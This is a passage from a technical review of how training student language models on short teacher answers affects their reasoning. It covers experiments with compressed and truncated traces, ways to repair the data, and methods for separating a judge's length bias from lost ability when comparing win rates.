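| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 5 → 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 5 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15 → 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 24 → 13 |

The largest model's fall from 24 problems to 13 is convincing, with a p-value of about 0.007 if we treat the two runs as separate samples. The other four falls could each be chance, including the one from 15 to 9. It is more persuasive that all five models got worse, which would happen only about one time in 32 if each score were equally likely to rise or fall.

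The first three models are also a poor test of the theory because they rarely corrected themselves to begin with. Kim and colleagues found between 11 and 25 cases per model in these models' ordinary traces where the model made a mistake, noticed it and reached the correct answer, compared with 731 and 680 for the two DeepSeek models. If the falls for the first three models are real, the loss of self-correction can explain little of them, and something else about the training probably caused them.

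The paper goes too far in claiming that the training traces differed from a model's natural reasoning only in the absence of doubt. An instruction to proceed directly probably also makes the model try fewer alternatives and write less, and requiring it to still reach the correct answer may favour easier problems. Training a model on its own text does not do this much harm by itself, though. In the experiment with 800 long traces, the 7B DeepSeek model lost only about four points on AIME24.

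Two further experiments changed what a model wrote without training it. In one, researchers blocked the uncertainty markers while 14B and 32B DeepSeek models answered. Accuracy fell by around 10%, much less than the 32B model lost through training. The models sometimes found other ways to express doubt, so the drop probably understates how much expressing doubt helps. The larger loss from training also suggests that training removed more than the markers themselves.

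In the other experiment, the researchers took failed attempts by two models that rarely express doubt about their own work, cut each attempt off partway, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the attempts then reached the correct answer. When the researchers cut an attempt at 90% of its length and inserted nothing, the model almost never recovered. The phrase doesn't identify the mistake, so the models must have been able to find some of their own errors when prompted to look. But inserting it also made them write more. The experiment also covered only failed attempts, and the same phrase might sometimes lead a model to abandon a correct solution.

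Much of the doubt in ordinary traces is unnecessary. When reasoning models questioned a step without having met an obvious error, they were on a wrong path only 24.4% of the time on average, so about three in four of these checks used tokens without changing anything useful. This is why people who want cheaper models are keen to cut such checks, but careless cuts are risky because the remaining checks may save the answer.

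### A teacher that is too brief

In all the experiments so far that trained on text, the short text also lacked reasoning. A teacher that only scores the student's tokens avoids this problem because it supplies no text that could leave out steps. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined such a teacher with rewards for correct answers.

When an answer earns an above-average reward, their method divides the reward among its tokens according to how much more likely each token is under the teacher than under the student, compared with the other tokens in the same answer. When an answer earns a below-average reward, the method doesn't use the teacher, because the researchers found that the student would otherwise learn to avoid tokens that are likely under the teacher. Training a Qwen3-4B student this way raised its average score across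 ten mathematics benchmarks from 46.33 to 58.96, compared with 58.98 for its teacher and 55.97 for a student trained by ordinary on-policy distillation from the same teacher.

But the method didn't work well with every teacher. Wang and colleagues mention "failure cases with overly compressed teachers", whose reasoning had become too short. A likely cause is that a very brief teacher gives low probabilities to the tokens that begin a check or an alternative approach, so those tokens get a smaller share of the reward, even in answers that were correct because of them. Missing steps in copied text can't be the cause, because the student learned only from answers it had written itself.

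A teacher that writes short answers doesn't always harm the student. LMSYS's student became more accurate with such a teacher. The effect may depend on how much the developers shortened the teacher's reasoning and what they removed.

### Length or missing steps

Most of the harm in these studies probably comes from missing search and checking, and short length is a symptom. Fewer tokens don't always mean worse reasoning. The LMSYS student and the chemistry student both improved while writing less. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made Qwen3-8B's reasoning shorter and less tentative with almost no loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues' student lost accuracy on general knowledge even though its responses grew longer.

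Length still matters because searching for a solution takes tokens, and a student that has learned to stop early may finish before it finds its mistake. The experiments don't show how much of the loss comes from this, because none of them shortened the reasoning while keeping every useful step, or lengthened it without adding any. A direct test would be to pad Kim and colleagues' short traces with restatements to about 12,000 tokens and train another copy of the model on them. If its AIME24 score still fell to about 20%, length would not be the cause, but if it stayed near 50%, the missing steps would matter much less than they now seem to.

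In the invented case, the danger depends on what happened to the student's reasoning trace, which the team's token counts leave out. These studies give little reason to expect a loss of ability if the teacher's short answers came with full traces, or if training didn't change the student's own trace. The loss could be severe if the teacher hid its reasoning and the team trained the student to answer with little or no trace. The student might then omit the router's password warning because it no longer works out what a factory reset does.

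## Choosing and repairing short teacher data

A team whose existing teacher answers are shorter than its baseline's can train on them as they are, repair them first, or collect new ones. The right choice depends on what the short answers leave out.

### Finding out what is missing

The first step is to run the baseline on the same prompts and calculate the length gap for each type of task. In the invented case, the teacher averages 250 tokens and the baseline 400. Suppose the prompts are split equally among factual questions, requests for instructions and requests for explanations. Both models might average 100 tokens on the factual questions. On instructions, the teacher might average 250 tokens and the baseline 400, and on explanations, the teacher 400 and the baseline 700. A third of the data would need no repair for length, and the explanations would need the closest checking.

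An overall average length can also mostly reflect one kind of prompt. In the *Compress-Distill* data (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026), 59% of one teacher's reasoning traces were for questions from a single set of medical exams. That teacher averaged 1,750 characters of reasoning on easy arithmetic problems and 18,734 on graduate-level science questions.

The next step is to read perhaps 50 pairs of answers for each type of task and list what only the baseline's answer contains. Some items will be filler, some useful detail like the router's password warning, and others reasoning, such as the steps for finding which fault explains the symptoms. If 10 of the 50 teacher answers lack a detail that users need, the true share of such answers is probably between 11% and 33%, which is enough to show that the data need work.

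If the teacher's short answers leave out only filler, the team can use the data as they are. Missing detail is a problem, and missing reasoning is a more serious one.

### Shortening traces on purpose

Griot and colleagues ran the largest test of deliberate shortening. Two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, answered questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. The researchers kept only traces that led to the correct answer, about 283,000 from one teacher and 282,000 from the other. Two more models, Llama 3.3-70B and the smaller Ministral-3-14B, then shortened each trace, with instructions to keep its essential steps, key insights and final answer. The compressed traces were 9% to 21% as long as the originals.

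The researchers trained four students on the raw traces, on each compressed version, or on final answers alone. They did 48 main runs, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The table shows overall accuracy after full fine-tuning on the Qwen teacher's data. It includes a control with truncated traces, explained in the next subsection.

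| Student | Raw | Compressed by Llama | Compressed by Ministral | Truncated | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2% | 48.1% | 50.0% | 48.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.5% | 66.5% | 65.2% | 59.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6% | 83.4% | 81.7% | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 76.9% | 75.4% | 76.9% | not run |

Raw traces gave the best overall accuracy in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. But compressing the traces made training 2.0 to 7.6 times faster and the students' reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter. A team that serves millions of requests might accept a loss of three to five points of accuracy for those savings.

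The loss varied by subject. For the three larger students in the table, raw traces led by 4.7 to 8.5 points in medicine but by 1.4 to 4.0 in science. Griot and colleagues suggest that medical traces contain many separate facts, such as dosages and contraindications, with little repetition, so each cut does more harm. The router warning is also this kind of detail.

The students' reasoning also came out about as long as the compressed traces. Llama's versions averaged 1,008 characters, and students of every size trained on them typically wrote between 1,004 and 1,085. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) reports a similar result for traces with the less important tokens removed. When the training traces kept 70% of their tokens, the student's reasoning fell from 189 tokens to 134. With this much training on similar questions, a student can close the whole length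 gap rather than half of it.

Training on answers alone was the worst option, but its lowest scores partly reflect students that failed to stop at the right point. After full fine-tuning, the two Qwen students hit the 8,192-token limit on 99.9% of questions, while the Llama student typically wrote two tokens. The 9B student's LoRA run is more informative because its answers ended normally. It scored 31.9% in mathematics, compared with 94.3% after LoRA training on raw traces.

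These results have limits for a team with a chat model. Most of the students were base models without chat training. Griot and colleagues compared students trained on different sets with each other, but not with the student before training, so the results don't show whether a capable student would lose ability it already had. All the questions had checkable answers, so leaving out a useful explanation didn't lower a student's score.

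### Truncation as a control

Compressed traces have fewer tokens than raw ones, and another model has selected and rewritten them. To separate these effects, Griot and colleagues cut each raw trace from the Qwen teacher to within one token of the length of its Ministral version and attached the correct answer. A student therefore trains on as many tokens per example with truncated traces as with compressed ones. If only the amount of text mattered, both students should do equally well.

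The overall scores nearly support this. The 9B student scored slightly higher overall when trained on truncated traces than on Ministral's compressed ones, but the mathematics scores from the same runs are very different.

| Student | Raw | Compressed by Llama | Compressed by Ministral | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 64.1% | 49.9% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 67.1% | 70.2% | 68.1% | 37.7% |
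| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.4% | 92.1% | 89.5% | 61.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 94.6% | 88.6% | 87.8% | 45.3% |

In mathematics, the content of the remaining text clearly matters. A compressed trace still covers the steps from the problem to the answer, whereas a truncated one stops partway and then gives an answer that the text hasn't derived. A team that looked only at the overall score could conclude that truncation was harmless, because most of the test questions are multiple choice and many need little reasoning. In science, for example, the 9B student trained with LoRA on answers alone scored 91.1%, only about three points below the same student trained on raw traces.

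The control is imperfect because truncation keeps the teacher's wording while compression replaces it with another model's, so the two sets differ in style as well as content. Matching the lengths of the training traces also didn't make the students' reasoning equally long. The 9B student's median was 316 tokens after training on truncated traces and 148 after training on Ministral's. The control also doesn't establish whether raw traces beat compressed ones because they contain more exploration or because they provide several times as much text to learn from. Training on raw traces for only a fraction of the questions, with the same total number of tokens as the compressed set, would help separate these explanations.

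When the Llama student learned from the Qwen teacher, compressed traces gave better mathematics scores than raw ones. Griot and colleagues attribute this to the token limit. The student trained on raw traces reached the limit on 6.1% of all questions, often while working through long calculations. With gpt-oss-120B as the teacher, whose traces were about half as long, raw traces gave the Llama student 81.2% in mathematics and compressed ones 70.9% or less. A team that compares long and short data therefore needs to check how many answers the limit cut off.

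### Why small students sometimes do better with short traces

By contrast, *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that students with 3 billion parameters or fewer tended to learn more from short traces than from long ones. But Griot and colleagues' smallest student, with 0.8 billion parameters, did best overall with raw traces.

The amount of training data could explain much of the difference. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) note that the earlier result comes from a relatively small dataset of about 8,000 examples. They trained nine chat models on between 8,000 and 220,000 long mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1. With 8,000 traces, accuracy generally fell, and Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original score. Accuracy rose again with more traces. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its starting point after 16,000, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was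 slightly above its own after 32,000. The smallest models had not fully recovered even after 220,000 traces, when Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma scored 15%, down from 24%.

Luo and colleagues suggest that a student first copies the style of long reasoning and only later learns to use it. After training on 8,000 examples, Qwen models reconsidered an earlier step in about 75% of their responses, up from under 5%. In the two models for which the researchers report the difference, these responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others. On simple arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, while its accuracy fell by 30%. The student had learned to write "wait" without learning to find its mistakes, and the extra steps gave it more chances to make them. With more training, answers became both shorter and more accurate.

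Long traces can do harm at first and help later. A pilot that compares short and long traces on a few thousand examples could therefore favour short ones even if long ones would give better results with the full dataset.

How the short traces were made also matters. In *Small Models Struggle*, the long and short traces came from different teachers, so the short ones were complete solutions by a model that normally writes briefly, whereas Griot and colleagues made theirs by summarizing long traces. Griot and colleagues also used two teachers that differed in verbosity, and the terser one was usually the better teacher. After full fine-tuning on raw traces, the 0.8B student scored 57.7% with gpt-oss-120B as the teacher and 53.2% with the wordier Qwen teacher. The Llama student scored 75.4% and 71.5% respectively, and the 9B student scored 86.6% with either. The teachers differ in more than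 length, but this is decent evidence that a naturally concise teacher can be a good choice, even though compressing a verbose teacher's text lowers accuracy.

Student size matters, but 3 billion parameters is not a reliable dividing line. *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?* (2026) reports that a dataset of long reasoning caused severe forgetting in a Polish model with 8 billion parameters, but raised the scores of another with 11 billion by 12.3% and 15.0% on two reasoning tests. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) found that short to medium traces did slightly better than long ones on average across three models.

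With a small student and fewer than about 10,000 examples, short but complete solutions are safer. *Small Models Struggle* also proposes mixing one long trace with every four short ones. With 100,000 examples or more, the case for full traces is much stronger, except perhaps for students with about 1 billion parameters or fewer.

### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

A student can also lose ability simply because another model wrote its training text. In experiments from May 2026, researchers trained several students, including Qwen and Llama models, on other models' answers to Alpaca's everyday prompts. The students mostly kept their scores in general knowledge and following instructions, but some did much worse on two sets of mathematics problems, particularly on harder problems. Removing the few mathematics questions from the training data made no difference.

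The losses varied widely between student-teacher pairs, and weak teachers can't explain all of them. Qwen models also got worse at mathematics after training on answers from two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers think the students had adopted a way of reasoning that they had never practised on hard problems.

The best evidence for this is how easily the students recovered. A little more training on ordinary chat answers, which each student had written before it learned from the teacher, usually restored most of the lost accuracy. These answers had little to do with the test problems, so the students can't have relearned the mathematics from them and must still have had the ability. Llama 70B recovered less completely when the researchers had trained all of its weights.

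The researchers didn't match the lengths of the answers, so shorter working may have contributed to the losses. Two other runs suggest length wasn't the main cause. Training on another model's lists of three-digit numbers did much less harm than training on its chat answers, even though the lists are very short. And students that trained on their own answers, written in the style of a pirate, got almost no worse at mathematics. A strange surface style therefore seems fairly harmless if the student wrote the underlying answer itself.

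Short text can also do harm even when its style is familiar, as Kim and colleagues found when they trained a model on its own short traces. Short answers from an outside teacher could do harm through both their length and their unfamiliar style.

One way to separate the effect of the teacher's style from the effect of missing content is to train two copies of the student. One copy learns from the teacher's answers, and the other learns from the student's own rewrites of those answers, with the same content and about the same length. If only the first copy gets worse at reasoning, the teacher's style is the likely cause. If both get worse by the same amount, the team should look at what the answers leave out.

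### Mixing in the student's own answers

If style is the problem, the simplest repair is to mix answers that the student wrote before training into the teacher's data. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested this on Qwen3-32B, whose accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had fallen after SFT on Claude's answers. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated, everyday prompts from the start recovered most of the loss. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts did not, so the benefit depended on the student having written the added text.

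It also matters when Qwen's answers are added. When the researchers added them only after the main training, the model's GPQA score recovered, but the model lost some of what the main training had taught it. Mixing them in from the start avoided this trade-off. GPQA is only one test, though, and the researchers note that reasoning could still be worse on prompts like those in the teacher's data.

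This repair also raises the average length of the training answers, because the student's earlier answers are as long as the baseline's. In the invented case, equal numbers of 250-token and 400-token answers would average 325 tokens. That helps if the team wants to preserve longer answers, but not if the purpose of the distillation was to make answers shorter.

Similar training may restore reasoning that a student has stopped using. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compared a model trained repeatedly on the same solutions with one trained on them once. After both were trained further on answers alone, their median responses were 103 and 1,294 tokens, respectively. Forcing the first model to open its reasoning block did not undo the damage, but a few updates on the base model's own correct solutions to new problems brought the reasoning back. The paper concludes that the later training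 had suppressed the model's reasoning without removing it.

### Rewriting the teacher's answers

Another option is to have the student rewrite the teacher's answers in its own words before training on them. De la Fuente and Conmy had either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite GPT-4.1's responses. The student kept more of its GPQA accuracy after training on its own rewrites than on GPT-4.1's. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered accuracy, while those by Qwen3.6-27B preserved it about as well as the student's own. The rewriter's similarity to the student therefore seems to matter more than its ability. However, the student learned the target behaviour less strongly from its own rewrites.

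*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) proposes having the teacher and student take turns writing a single answer. The teacher writes the parts that require skill, and the student writes the parts that are mainly style.

Rewriting can't restore content that the teacher never wrote. One way to add missing reasoning is to give a model the short answer and ask it to fill in the steps. *Recursive Offline Distillation* found that performance fell when every trace was produced this way, but improved when the method was used only for questions that the model had first got wrong. This fits Kim and colleagues' results with solution-guided traces.

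### Asking for fuller answers

If the teacher's answers lack useful detail, the direct remedy is to ask for it. Asking for warnings, exceptions and reasons should work better than asking for more words, which could just add padding. If the team leaves the request out of the training prompts, the student should learn to include these details by default. Asking for detail can't supply the reasoning trace that a commercial teacher hides, however. The teacher will probably respond with a longer write-up instead.

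There is little direct evidence for this remedy. *Hide to See* (2026) trained a student that reads both images and text on 19,000 correct traces from a teacher. Doubling the teacher's token limit from 4,096 to 8,192, with the same number of traces, raised the student's average score from 47.34 to 51.01. The higher limit may also have let in harder problems whose solutions exceeded the old limit, so length may not explain the whole gain.

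Another option is to switch teachers, but a teacher's own score is a poor guide to how well its student will perform. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts scored between 19.7 and 22.8. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 but produced the weakest student, which copied the length of Kimi-K3's reasoning without matching its performance. Training a small student on each candidate's answers is a better test, provided each set is large enough to avoid the early drop that Luo and colleagues found.

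### Protecting the student's own reasoning

A team that wants only the style or format of the teacher's final answers can exclude the student's reasoning from the training loss. *Why2Speak* (2026) did this with a model that decides whether to intervene, keeping the model's own reasoning trace in the training text but computing the loss only on the final decision. The model still reasoned on about 99% of test examples, whereas training on decisions without a trace suppressed its reasoning. However, it didn't improve on hard cases. The training used only traces that already led to the right decision, so the model had little new to learn.

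The May 2026 experiments support the same approach. Some Qwen3 models were trained on another model's answers while their own reasoning mode was off, then tested with it on. They lost less accuracy than models whose reasoning had come to imitate the teacher's.

On-policy distillation also avoids copying the teacher's text. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a teacher that excessive SFT had damaged.

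| Benchmark | Before SFT | Damaged teacher | Student after on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 44.8% | 42.0% | 46.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 30.0% | 24.5% | 27.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43.6% | 36.4% | 43.0% |

The student beat its teacher on all three tests, so it didn't simply inherit the teacher's damage. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the teacher's problem wasn't specifically that it wrote too little. Wang and colleagues' failures with overly compressed teachers show that the method doesn't always protect a student from a teacher's brevity. A team that has only the teacher's text also can't use the method.

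 Users' complaints and follow-up questions can show which missing details matter enough to justify collecting new data.

### Filtering the data with a judge

Developers can also have a teacher write several answers to each prompt and keep those that a judge scores highest. If the judge's scores depend on length, this changes the length of the training data. When scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, the average length of the selected answers shifts by

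$$\Delta L \approx r \, k \, \sigma$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the answers' lengths, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the lengths, and $k$ is how many standard deviations the average score of the selected answers lies above the overall average. Keeping the top quarter gives a $k$ of about 1.27. If the correlation were 0.3 and the standard deviation 80 tokens, the teacher's average length would rise by about 30 tokens, from 250 to 280.

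If the judge marks down longer answers, as several judges from 2026 did with padded ones, the correlation could be −0.3. The average would then fall to 220 tokens, and the filter would shorten data that were already short. The student would learn the judge's preference for shorter answers, and the same judge could later give it higher scores for following that preference.

In the Alpaca data described earlier, the answers that GPT-3.5 rated highest were longer than average. Some of them were probably better answers, so the difference in length doesn't measure the judge's bias, but a test with expansion pairs would.

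Keeping only correct answers can also change the mix of easy and hard questions. Griot and colleagues' Qwen teacher answered 99.0% of the easy arithmetic problems correctly but only 68.2% of the graduate-level science questions, which had the longest traces. Discarding wrong answers therefore removed a larger share of the hard questions.

A judge may also fail to detect what short text lacks. Griot and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B compare the Qwen teacher's compressed traces with the originals, and it rated about 98% of them faithful. Students trained on those traces still did worse than students trained on the raw ones. The ratings may have been correct, since the judge's instructions allowed the compressed version to omit redundant exploration. A faithful trace can still leave out steps that would have helped a student learn.

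Before training, the team should compare the lengths of the selected and rejected answers for each type of task. If the judge's choices have shifted the lengths, the team can choose the best answers within narrow length bands, so that a short answer competes only with other short ones. This keeps the judge from changing the average length much, but it can't add useful content that is missing from all the candidates.

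## Comparing a student that writes shorter answers with its baseline

A student's win rate against its baseline can reflect the judge's preference for length, the content the student leaves out and any ability the student has lost. To separate these effects, the team needs a third set of answers, from the baseline when it is told to be about as brief as the student. This concise baseline matches the student's answer length but keeps the original model's abilities.

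### Three comparisons

Using one judge, one judging prompt and both orders, the team runs three comparisons on the same prompts:

1. The student against the ordinary baseline. This is the difference users will notice, but it mixes all three effects.
2. The student against the concise baseline. The lengths match, so a preference for length should hardly matter.
3. The concise baseline against the ordinary one. Both sets of answers come from the same model, so the result shows how much brevity costs with this judge.

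The second comparison also shows whether training achieved more than an instruction would have. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) used a similar control with a small distilled model that summarises and classifies articles. The student wrote better summaries than the untrained model, even when the untrained model had a few worked examples in its prompt, but it was no better overall at classification than the untrained model with examples. If a short-answer student only matches its concise baseline, adding one sentence to the prompt might have worked as well as training.

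The third comparison has to use a single model. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* compares models with different styles to check its judge for length bias, and finds that wordier answers don't get higher scores. But the wordier models may also have been weaker, which could hide a preference for length.

### Writing the concise baseline

*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) describes two ways to shorten answers. One is to add "Answer within X words" to the prompt, with X taken from the length of a suitable answer. The other is to tell the model to cut down on particular kinds of text, such as conversational remarks, repetition and irrelevant information.

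The team can set the baseline's word limit separately for each prompt, based on the number of words the student wrote. A single limit for all prompts could match the average length but leave large gaps on individual prompts. Models often miss a word limit, so it helps to generate several baseline answers under slightly different limits and keep the one closest in length to the student's. The team should choose by length alone.

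The judge should see only the user's original prompt. If it also sees the word limit, it may reward the concise baseline for obeying an instruction that the student never received.

### Adding the log-odds

The three results should roughly fit together. The odds of winning are the win rate divided by the rest, so a win rate of 36% means odds of 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56. If the judge's preferences are consistent, the odds from the second and third comparisons multiply to give the odds for the first. Equivalently, their logarithms add up:

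$$\operatorname{logit}(w_{SB}) \approx \operatorname{logit}(w_{SC}) + \operatorname{logit}(w_{CB}), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(w) = \log\frac{w}{1-w}$$

Here $w_{SB}$ and $w_{SC}$ are the student's win rates against the ordinary and concise baselines, and $w_{CB}$ is the concise baseline's win rate against the ordinary one.

Suppose the concise baseline wins 36% against the ordinary baseline and the student wins 54% against the concise one. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The log-odds are −0.575 and +0.160, which add up to −0.415, and

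$$w_{SB} \approx \operatorname{logistic}(-0.415) \approx 40\%$$

If the student's observed win rate is also 40%, its shorter answers can account for the whole shortfall. The raw win rate does not show that the student does slightly better than the baseline when their answers are equally short.

The same 40% can also occur if shortening the baseline's answers barely hurts its results and the student loses to the baseline when their answers are equally long.

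| Comparison | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| Concise baseline against ordinary baseline | 36% | 48% |
| Student against concise baseline | 54% | 42% |
| Student against ordinary baseline, predicted | 40% | 40% |
| Student against ordinary baseline, observed | 40% | 40% |

Brevity explains little of the second student's shortfall, because its original model could write answers just as short and lose only two points. A length correction that raised this student's win rate to 50% would be wrong because it would hide a real problem.

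The first student's apparent gain is uncertain because 54% is close to 50%. With 400 prompts and no ties, the 95% interval is about 49% to 59%, which includes 50%, meaning no gain. With 800 prompts, it is about 51% to 57%. The predicted 40% is less certain because it combines two estimates. With 800 prompts, its interval is roughly 35% to 45% if the two errors are independent. They aren't quite independent, because the same concise answers appear in both comparisons. A better method is to resample the prompts many times, keeping all the verdicts for each prompt together.

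### When the numbers don't add up

A judge's preferences can be inconsistent. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo judge answers to AlpacaEval's instructions from groups of three models. The judge's three preferences contradicted each other on 8.5% of instructions when the models were similar in strength, and on 4.0% when their strengths clearly differed. A student and two versions of its baseline are likely to be similar in strength. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the figure was above 20% whatever the models' strengths.

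Averaging removed most of these contradictions. In one example, adding the log-odds predicted a win rate of 68% and the observed rate was 72%, so a four-point discrepancy is not a concern. Xu and colleagues also found that running both orders, instead of assigning the order at random, reduced contradictions by 17% to 44% for the stronger judge. Allowing the judge to declare ties made them more common.

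Average win rates can also deviate from the formula when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose half the prompts are factual questions, on which the concise baseline wins 50% of the time and the student beats it 78% of the time. On the other half, which ask for explanations, these figures are 22% and 30%. The overall averages are still 36% and 54%, from which the formula predicted that the student would win 40% of the time. Calculating each half separately predicts that it will win 78% of the factual comparisons and 11% of the explanations, or 44% overall. The team should therefore repeat the calculation for each type of task, which in this case would also show that the student is bad at explanations.

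If the observed and predicted win rates still differ by more than the margin of error, the direct comparison is the better measure of how the student does against the ordinary baseline, and the other two comparisons aren't enough by themselves to explain the result.

### Why 36% is not all bias

An instruction to write less changes an answer's content as well as its length, so reading the concise baseline's 36% as a 14-point length bias would be a mistake. The baseline may drop the router's password warning, give one example instead of three, or cut a step the reader needs.

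Dubois and colleagues asked models to be concise while keeping all the necessary information. After the length correction, GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers had a win rate of only 41.9% against its ordinary ones. If the prompt had changed only length and the correction had worked perfectly, the figure would have been 50%, so either the correction was incomplete or the concise answers were worse in some way.

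A length limit can also make an answer wrong if the answer has to contain the working. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) tested accuracy on competition mathematics under increasingly tight token limits. With no limit, answers averaged 220 words and 69.4% were correct. With a limit of 400 tokens, they averaged 120 words and 61.9% were correct. With a limit of 100 tokens, they averaged 31 words and 41.9% were correct. These questions depend on intermediate steps, so a limit would probably do less harm to a recipe.

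This also affects the second comparison. The student has practised writing short answers, while the baseline is following an unfamiliar instruction. The student may have scored 54% because it learned to choose what to include, or because the word limit made the baseline's answers awkward. To find out which is more likely, the team can create a second concise baseline that is told to remove only filler. If the student beats the word-limited baseline but not this one, the word limit is probably responsible. The new baseline's answers may be longer than the student's, though, because there might not be enough filler to remove.

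### Padding the student's answers

The team can also pad the student's answers to the baseline's length without adding content, using the same checks as for expansion pairs. It then compares the padded answers with the ordinary baseline's and measures how the student's win rate changes.

Suppose adding empty words to the first student's answers raises its win rate from 40% to 48%. That closes most of the gap with the baseline and is strong evidence of length bias. If the win rate rises only to 41%, the baseline's advantage probably comes from the content of its extra words. If it falls to 35%, the judge penalizes padding, as several judges from 2026 did, so length alone can't explain the baseline's advantage.

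The test can't completely rule out length bias. Padding makes an answer more tedious, and the judge's penalty for that could cancel out a small preference for length. Comparing the padded answers with the student's original ones is also useful, because any difference between them must come from the padding.

The team can also ask the student for fuller answers, allowing enough length to match the baseline's. If the student then includes the password warning, it still has the knowledge and left it out by default. If it still omits the warning, the result is harder to interpret, because some kinds of training make a model less responsive to requests about length.

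### Tasks with checkable answers and human readers

A judge may miss a drop in the student's capability, especially if the student's mistakes are well written. The team therefore needs tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, code with tests and factual questions with an answer key. Length bias can't affect these scores. Mathematics scores did fall below their starting level for three of the four SFT students that Chen and colleagues trained on short commercial answers.

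The student and the baseline should attempt the same problems, with a token limit that neither often reaches. The problems need to be hard enough for search and checking to affect the results. McNemar's test can then compare the two models' results problem by problem.

Having people judge a sample of the answers shows whether readers miss what the student left out. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* calls a human-labelled set of about 50 items the most valuable next step for its own evaluation. Fifty items are enough to find common faults, but a win rate from 50 pairs has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 7 for 200 pairs.

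A random sample of pairs gives an estimate of the human win rate. A separate sample of pairs that the student lost is more useful for finding out why it lost. Readers shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, and they should list anything in one answer that they would miss in the other. People, like LLM judges, tend to prefer longer answers, so this list is more informative than their preference alone.

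The table shows what to expect if only one cause is present.

| Test | Judge prefers length | Student omits useful content | Student has lost ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise baseline against ordinary baseline | Below 50% | Below 50% if it omits the same content | No information |
| Student against concise baseline | About 50% | About 50% if both omit the same content | Below 50% |
| Padding the student's answers | Win rate rises | Little change or a fall | Little change or a fall |
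| Asking the student for fuller answers | Win rate recovers | Win rate recovers | Student still loses |
| Tasks with checkable answers | No change | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Readers' lists | Little missing | Useful details missing | Errors, or missing details |

The padding test and the readers' lists can separate length bias from missing content, but the first two rows can't, because the concise baseline may omit the same things as the student. A student that has lost no ability may also lose to the concise baseline if it makes worse choices about what to cut. For example, the concise baseline might keep the password warning and drop the greeting, while the student does the opposite.

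### When the lengths hardly overlap

This procedure takes more work than calculating a length-controlled win rate because it requires three sets of answers and several extra tests. The regression behind the length-controlled win rate needs only the verdicts from the first comparison. But if the student writes shorter answers than the baseline on nearly every prompt, there are almost no pairs of equal length, so the corrected win rate is an extrapolation.

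AlpacaEval's formula can fail when the student's answers are shorter than the baseline's by a similar amount on almost every prompt. Suppose they average 100 tokens fewer, with a standard deviation of 25. Nearly all the gaps are then between 50 and 150 tokens, which the formula's tanh scaling turns into values between −0.96 and −1.00. The length variable is then almost constant, so the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the model.

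The corrected win rate then depends on how the regression penalizes large coefficients. Suppose the raw win rate is 40% and the regression has no instruction term. If a weak penalty applies only to the length coefficient, the model term accounts for nearly all of the shortfall from 50%, and the corrected win rate stays at about 40%. If the same penalty applies to both coefficients, each term accounts for about half of the shortfall, and the corrected win rate is about 45%. Both figures come from the same verdicts, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

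To check how much the two models' answer lengths overlap, the team can plot the difference in length for every prompt and count how often the student's answer is shorter, similar or longer. With 800 prompts, the student might write at least 10% less than the baseline on 740, a similar amount on 48 and at least 10% more on 12. Most of the evidence about how the models compare at equal length would then come from those 48 pairs, whose win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points. Repeating the count for each type of task will show whether the 48 pairs are typical of the rest.

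Fitting the regression in several ways also helps, for instance with a straight line instead of the tanh function and with a stronger or weaker penalty. If the corrected win rate changes from 44% to 52% between fits, the result depends more on the assumptions than on the data.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) shows how to present the overlap between models' answer lengths. For models that read images and text, it plots accuracy against answer length and puts each model's full range of lengths underneath, so readers can see where the models can be compared. One model averaged about 39 tokens and its competitor 62. The first was 17.1 percentage points more accurate, or 17.6 points with length held fixed. Both averages were on a flat part of the curve, so the difference in length hardly affected the accuracy gap.

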